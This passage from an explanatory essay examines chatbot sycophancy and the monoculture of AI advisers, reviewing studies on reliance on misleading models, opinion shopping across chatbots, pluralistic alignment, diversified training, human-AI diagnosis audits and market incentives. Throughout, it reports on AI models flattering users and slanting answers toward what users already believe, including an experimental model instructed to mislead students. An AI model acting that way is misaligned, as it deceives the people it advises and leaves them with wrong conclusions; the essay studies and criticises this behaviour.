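| Confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Students who received feedback relied much less on a model that had misled them. For students who received none, four earlier wrong answers made no significant difference to how much they relied on the model, even if they began with a correct answer they felt sure about. The unsure students without feedback reported more errors when they rated a model that had always been wrong, but this suspicion did not stop them from adopting its answer.

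Jones and colleagues also found that flattering the student was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion. This is a correlation, so the flattery may not have persuaded the students.

Unlike the model in this experiment, ordinary chatbots are not always wrong, and their makers do not instruct them to deceive. But in one respect, flattery may be harder to detect than that model's errors. The model had to talk students out of their answers, which gave them a reason to examine its arguments, while a flattering chatbot endorses what the user already believes.

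A family quarrel also rarely produces the feedback the students needed. If the teenager and the mother make up a week later, that doesn't show which chatbot was right about the evening. A second chatbot can partly replace feedback, because if one says the teenager wasn't at fault and the other disagrees, at least one is wrong. But the teenager still has to work out which, and may prefer the more welcome answer.

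### Asking until a chatbot agrees

A person who asks several chatbots can stop as soon as one of them approves. This is opinion shopping, and it can make having several independent advisers a disadvantage.

The flatterers described earlier approve of 90% of people who are right and 50% of people who are wrong, so approval from one of them raises a 50% chance of being right to 64%. Suppose people consult up to three of these advisers, whose errors are independent, and stop at the first yes. Half of those who are wrong get a yes from the first adviser, a quarter from the second and an eighth from the third, so 87.5% end up with approval. Nearly everyone who is right does too. Approval then raises the chance of being right from 50% to only about 53%, or 51% with five advisers.

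If all the advisers erred on the same cases, shopping around for a favorable opinion would not work, because the others would also refuse anyone the first adviser refused. With each additional independent adviser, an honest inquirer has another chance to hear an objection, but someone shopping for approval also has another chance to find an adviser who doesn't object.

Studies of advice taking suggest that people would be tempted to shop in this way, although none observed anyone switching between chatbots. Participants in the calorie experiment felt surer of their answers when they saw opinions close to their own, and users in the Stanford experiments preferred chatbots that flattered them. Someone with both tendencies would probably remember the approving answer as the good one.

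A prior opinion also makes it harder to use advice well. In three studies, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that people used others' opinions better when they had not formed their own first. Without an opinion of their own, though, they were less confident and did not realize that they had an advantage. People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel usually have an opinion already, and may have argued for it at length.

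People are sometimes right to reject an unwelcome answer. Many of the students who were confident and correct would have done better to ignore GPT-4.5, and a teenager whose chatbot has misread the story has good reason to ask again. But a chatbot's approval loses its value if the teenager keeps asking only until one approves. The teenager could avoid this by deciding beforehand how many chatbots to ask and reading every answer, including any that come after the first yes.

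## Proposals to keep AI advisers different from one another

Even a teenager who reads every chatbot's answer before deciding learns little if the chatbots all flatter their users in the same kinds of quarrels. Developers could make their assistants differ more from one another by changing the feedback they collect or how they train the assistants. People could keep a human among their advisers, and governments could encourage variety through rules and purchasing. Most of these proposals are meant to increase variety in general, so we often have to infer how much they would reduce flattery.

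### Feedback from people with different values

Raters can choose only among the answers they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) that those answers rarely reflect the range of values people hold. They first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, such as travel tips or help with writing, participants chose among four answers: two with opposite values, a balanced one, and a standard reply from Meta's Llama 3.3. The values came from two scales, one running from traditional and religious to secular, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with individual autonomy.

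Participants in every country differed widely in their preferences. But when 21 AI models answered the same requests in English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and autonomy. Only 41% of participants had preferences in the range that the models covered.

This narrowness limits what developers can learn from ratings. A grieving person might want a reply that draws on their faith, but developers can't learn that from their choice if all four candidate answers are secular. When models wrote four answers independently, only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values, and 30% included one that stressed security. Zhang and colleagues then asked for all four answers at once and specified that they should "represent diverse values". This raised the figures to 60% for traditional values and 53% for security.

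They also tested whether varied answers help in training. They took requests from PRISM, an earlier collection of ratings, and paired them with answers from one model, from 21 models, or from one model told to vary its answers. GPT-4o then chose the answers that best fitted a given value, such as tradition. Fine-tuning on either of the first two sets barely moved two Llama models towards that value. Models fine-tuned on the third set beat the originals on that value about 70% to 90% of the time.

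GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the results, and the tests did not use the Community Alignment dataset. The tests therefore show that a developer can teach a model a chosen set of values, but we don't know whether assistants trained on the dataset would differ from one another in when they flatter users.

For the dataset, 3,603 people in the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons, about two-thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 requests, so developers can see where people disagree. Labor is the main cost, since raters earned $28 to $90 an hour.

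Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that these raters favored agreeable answers by only a small margin. They recommend representative raters and varied answers, and suggest that developers check how their data are balanced so that the pressure to agree isn't concentrated on the claims that most need correcting.

Chatbots can have different values and still all flatter the user. One might tell the teenager that a family meal is sacred, and another that young people are entitled to have their needs met, but both would conclude that the anger is justified. Researchers surveying their values would count these chatbots as different, even though the teenager would get the same verdict from each.

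### Several viewpoints from one model

A developer who learns that people disagree still has to decide what the assistant should do about it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen and colleagues, distinguishes three aims:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society finds acceptable.
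- **Steerable pluralism:** the model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when asked to.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model's answers vary as a population's would. If 70% of people would blame the teenager, so would 70% of the model's answers.

Overton pluralism seems the most useful against flattery, because one answer would contain both the teenager's case and the mother's. But this works only if the model includes the mother's case among the reasonable views, and a model that adopts the teenager's framing may leave it out. Listing several views would also mislead people when only one is right, as when someone asks for the capital of Australia.

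Steerable pluralism comes closest to flattery. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization as a form of it, because the model adopts a particular user's values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving models a profile of the user increased inappropriate agreement on average. A steerable model could also help someone in a quarrel by taking the other party's perspective, but few people are likely to ask for that unprompted.

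Under distributional pluralism, neighbors who asked the same question would get different advice, as they would if each had asked a different friend. But each person would still hear only one answer, and anyone who disliked theirs could keep asking until they got one they preferred.

Later work has focused on how to build such models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, in which a general model draws on smaller models for particular communities and another model merges their views. The paper's own method is to train a single small model to present several perspectives. This is simpler, but all the perspectives come from one model, which may leave out the same objection every time. The modular system could keep its sources separate, but the merging model might drop a dissenting view, as could also happen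 in a model council.

### Training models to fail on different cases

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with a single dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. Their mathematics covers yes-or-no questions with a correct answer.

The simplest method is to train each model on its own share of the data. If a model trained on a fresh sample gets a particular case wrong with probability q, k models trained on separate samples all get it wrong with probability qᵏ. If q is 10%, three models all get the case wrong with probability 0.1%. But each model needs enough data to be accurate, so three models need three times as much data as one.

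A developer could instead train all the models on the same data and change only the random choices made during training. This helps when errors depend on those choices, but not when the data lack the necessary information. Suppose one person in 1,000 has an unusual circumstance that changes the right answer. A sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody like that, and every model trained on it may then make the same mistake. Reducing that chance to 1% takes a sample of about 4,600. Cohen and colleagues prove that some problems of this kind can't be solved without more data, whatever training method the developer uses.

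They also prove a more surprising result about models trained on the same data. Let ρ be the chance that a model's answer to a case changes when the training sample changes but the random choices stay the same. If q is below one half, then for most samples:

probability that all k models fail ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q at 5% and ρ at 1%, three models would fail together at most 0.8% of the time, for at least 90% of samples. A training method that is stable from one sample to the next therefore guarantees some independence between models trained on the same sample. But methods this stable need a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues consider it more practical to train each model on a separate sample when only a few models are needed.

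Splitting a fixed amount of training data between two models makes each one somewhat weaker. Cohen and colleagues report that, for some problems, two models trained on separate halves are still less likely to fail together than two copies of a model trained on all the data. A person with access to both models may therefore gain from the split, but a person who uses only one gets a worse adviser.

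Training models on separate samples would do less to correct a bias that runs through all the available text. Suppose that any model trained on a large sample of web text wrongly sides, nine times out of ten, with users who say they are exhausted. Three models trained on separate samples would all side with such a user 73% of the time (0.9³). Splitting the data makes the models' chance errors independent, but it doesn't remove the bias they share.

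### Keeping many models in use

Variety may matter more over time, because models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, simulated this with groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models. The models began as identical copies, and each learned from its own share of a fixed set of Wikipedia text. In every round the models wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among them for the next round of training.

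Hodel and West measured how well the models predicted genuine Wikipedia text. A single model did best at first because it had all the data, but it deteriorated quickly as it learned from its own output. The group of 16 started worse and improved. One model gave the best predictions on average over the first two or three rounds, but four models did better over all ten. When the models were nearly three times as large, the best number of models over ten rounds rose to 16.

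The results were similar when a tenth of the training text in each round was genuine. But the largest models had only about 350 million parameters, far fewer than commercial assistants have. The simulation included no users and did not measure flattery. If all the models tended to flatter users, exchanging text would probably preserve that tendency.

Commercial models are already making more varied claims. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics and sorted some 70 million claims by meaning. The variety of claims had risen substantially over three years, although every model still offered less variety than an ordinary web search. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones. Letting a model consult web pages increased the variety, but more for topics about some countries, such as the United States, than for others.

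Giving models different sources is therefore a fairly easy way to make their answers differ. But Wright and colleagues counted distinct claims, not distinct verdicts. By that measure, a model that gave the teenager 20 different reasons to be angry would be more varied than one that gave two, but it would probably be a worse adviser.

### When the most accurate adviser is worse for the group

Keeping advisers separate can mean giving up the most accurate one. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that this can benefit a group even when no member would gain by doing it alone.

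In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the remaining candidate it ranks highest. A firm can make its own ranking, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

The theorem has two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for private rankings of any accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever the other does, even though the two firms would hire better people if both used private rankings.

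Suppose that three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to any firm. A private ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. In one standard model of ranking errors, which makes a ranking less likely the more pairs it gets wrong, a firm can expect to hire a person worth:

| The firm uses | Other firm uses a private ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
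|---|---|---|
| A private ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whichever method the other uses, so both adopt it and get 6.18. If both had kept their private rankings, they would have got 6.21. When the firms share the algorithm, the one that hires second has to accept the second choice on a list that may be wrong, whereas with a private ranking it would assess the remaining candidates afresh.

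The loss in this example is less than 1%. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show that in a more general version of the model, firms that choose their own advice always get at least half of the best total they could have reached, which still allows a loss of up to half. The guarantee holds only if advice is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly, and without this condition the loss has no limit. An adviser that flatters breaks a similar condition whenever the person asking is in the wrong. But people with family quarrels aren't competing to hire the same person, so the theorem is only a loose guide to advice about those quarrels.

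Raghavan has since co-written a partial defense of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which argues that a single shared system can contain the variety that critics want. In the paper's simulations of hiring from 1,000 candidates, firms did best when they shared a system that averaged many independent estimates. Firms that used separate estimates did almost as well, and firms that shared a single estimate did worse. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that such an averaging system may not be practical to build. Somebody would have to keep producing the independent estimates, and averaging them would not remove a bias they all shared.

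Hedden and Raghavan are more persuaded by the objection that people who share one source may stop experimenting too soon. If a good option has a few unlucky results early, everyone who sees those results may abandon it. They prove that over a long enough period, groups that learn separately identify the better of two options more often than one group that shares all its information. They also note that large online platforms deliberately test less promising options, and that a few people who ignore the recommendations can provide much of the missing experimentation.

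### A person among the advisers

A human adviser may differ from a chatbot more than a second chatbot does. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, the teaching-case platform that Barnett and colleagues also used. They compared more than 40,000 lists of diagnoses from physicians with five-diagnosis lists from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2.

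Four of the five models did better than the average physician. But when a model left out the right diagnosis, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model, and a group of five physicians named it 55% to 65% of the time. Adding even one physician made every model more accurate.

However, the physicians' errors were correlated with the models'. Individual physicians named the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases but did markedly worse on those a model had missed. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.3 between a physician's errors and a model's, somewhat lower than the average of 0.39 in Kohli's panel of models, although the tasks were too different for a close comparison. In their own study, Zöller and colleagues found that models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong.

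These models are several generations old, and the physicians had no reason to please anybody. When someone asks about a quarrel, a friend may side with the person asking for advice as readily as a chatbot does. The friend's advantage more likely comes from knowing the family than from being human.

People and models can also lose their independence when they work together. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, describe an analysis of 58 cases from a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis. The model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. In another trial, incorrect advice from a model reduced physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though they had received 20 hours of training in using AI. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their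 own judgment before they see the model's.

A human adviser also costs time and money, and some people have nobody to ask.

### Measuring overlap before buying

Hospitals, schools and government departments that buy an assistant could check how far its errors overlap with those of their other advisers. Amoei and colleagues propose such an audit for hospitals. Clinicians and the model diagnose the same cases separately, and the hospital counts how often only the clinician is wrong, only the model is wrong, or both are.

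In an example with 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in only 0.71% of cases, so they fail together about twice as often as chance would predict. The model is still right in 8.0 of the 9.5 cases per hundred that the clinician gets wrong. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.1, but when errors are rare, even a weak correlation can make the overlap look alarming.

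The audit takes a lot of work. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if it and the clinicians fail together more than 1.2 times as often as expected by chance. Even a model whose errors were independent of the clinicians' would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000, because smaller samples leave too much uncertainty. The hospital would also have to repeat the audit after every important model update.

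A school district could adapt this method to test whether two chatbots flatter users in the same conversations. Flattery is far more common than the errors in the example, so the district would need fewer test conversations. If the two chatbots flattered in mostly the same conversations, contracting for both would add little independence. But the district would need a fair standard for deciding which replies were flattering.

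### Disclosure, subsidies and limits on dominance

Hodel and West propose three stages of policy, from the most to the least feasible. First, companies would have to disclose more about their systems' aims, outputs, training methods and data. Next, somebody would monitor how similar the companies' models are becoming. Finally, governments would subsidize specialized models that use less common data or serve minority communities, and might limit the dominance of any one model. Hedden and Raghavan note that some critics have gone further and proposed banning any one company's algorithm from dominating an entire sector of hiring or lending.

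Hodel and West point to banking as a precedent. The United States has a policy of preserving banks that serve minority communities and exempts credit unions from federal tax, partly so that financial institutions don't all fail together. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because regulators can see what a bank owns, while an AI company may not know every model that contributed to its training text.

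For flattery, the most useful disclosure would be the names of the "teacher" models that wrote a company's example answers or judged its training data. Blank and colleagues found that a varied pool of teachers can pass on less sycophancy than a single sycophantic one, but buyers can't tell which a company used. If they knew the teachers' names, they could choose two assistants with no teacher in common. Companies may resist because competitors could learn from the names how they built their products.

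A publicly funded model could be an alternative built under different incentives, because its makers would not have to keep users coming back. Its independence would depend on how they trained it. If they saved money by training it to copy the answers of a leading company's model, taxpayers would fund a second version of an adviser people already have. The makers would also have to protect the model from political interference and accept lower accuracy if their budget were smaller than the companies'.

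Governments could also make it easier to switch assistants, for example by requiring companies to let users take their conversation history with them. This would help people who are unhappy with a flattering assistant. But the history would also give the new assistant personal background, which tends to make assistants agree with the user more, so users who want an independent opinion might do better to leave it behind.

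### Whether competition leads back to flattery

Rival companies may all end up offering flattery if users want it. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The flattering one was the choice of 54.6% of them, well above the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

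A company that wanted the largest share of these users would build the flattering assistant. But 45% preferred one of the other two, which is a large market for a rival. Competition might therefore produce both kinds of assistant, but the people who most need to hear objections might be the least likely to choose an assistant that raises them.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that users like flattery only up to a point. Participants who didn't know which chatbot they were using slightly disliked a version made more sycophantic than the baseline. They also preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o, asking for it 5.6 percentage points more often. The two experiments are compatible if people like a certain amount of flattery but not more. The second paper suggests that companies may already have adjusted their models to that level. If so, competition would keep assistants from becoming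 ever more flattering, but it would also keep them about equally flattering.

Companies might have a reason to flatter even users who don't enjoy it. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) analyze an economic model in which a company wants its assistant to look as reliable as advertised, and users can't tell how reliable it is on their topic. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company does best by slanting some answers towards what users already believe. If they check all answers at the same rate, it does best by exaggerating how much its answers differ from those beliefs. In this model, honesty is never the company's best policy, however users check.

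This incentive would apply to every company whose users check answers in the same way. It would push rival assistants to agree with users on the same occasions, when the truth would be surprising. Independent auditors could check answers regardless of what the user expected, but the model implies that constant checking alone would not produce honest answers.

### Correcting the few models that everyone uses

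The alternative to making assistants more varied is to make the dominant ones less flattering. A company that corrects a popular model reaches everyone who uses it, including people who would never ask for a second opinion. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination in hiring may be easier to detect and remove when all the decisions depend on one algorithm.

Developers can reduce flattery in tests. In ELEPHANT, GPT-5 told both parties in a conflict that they weren't at fault just over half as often as GPT-4o did. In the newer FIGS tests, instructions to be accurate and warm cut the sycophancy of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash by more than half. But progress on one form of flattery doesn't guarantee progress on another, since GPT-5 endorsed users seeking general advice as readily as GPT-4o did.

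We can compare these reductions with the benefit of a second opinion. The table shows how often a user in the FIGS conversations would hear only flattery from two equally flattering advisers, at two levels of correlation between their errors. The correlation of 0.39 comes from Kohli's factual questions and is only a guess for flattery.

| Whom the user asks | Rates for GPT-6 Astra | Rates for Gemini 3.8 Flash |
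|---|---|---|
| One adviser, no added instructions | 27% | 64% |
| Two such advisers, correlation 0.39 | 15% | 50% |
| Two such advisers, correlation 0 | 8% | 41% |
| One adviser with added instructions | 8% | 25% |
| Two advisers with added instructions, correlation 0.39 | 4% | 13% |

For GPT-6 Astra, the instructions help about as much as a second adviser whose errors are completely unrelated to the first's. For Gemini, they help much more. Users also don't have to find a second chatbot, compare its answer or resist choosing the more welcome one. On these figures, correcting a popular model looks like the faster way to reduce flattery, though the last row suggests that a second adviser would still be useful afterwards.

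A corrected adviser would still make mistakes, and all its users would be exposed to the same ones. A tenant who was told the wrong notice period would still find that the neighbors had been told the same thing. Some mistakes might come from the correction itself, if the model learned to challenge people who were right. Users would also depend on the company to keep the correction in place, because an update could undo it for all of them at once.

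Even an adviser that never flattered anyone would apply one standard to every household on questions of value. Some families think a fifteen-year-old should be able to make dinner, and others think a parent should have arranged it. An assistant could candidly tell every teenager that they should be able to make dinner, and people would hear the other view only from somebody else. The assistant would also still have only the teenager's account of the evening.
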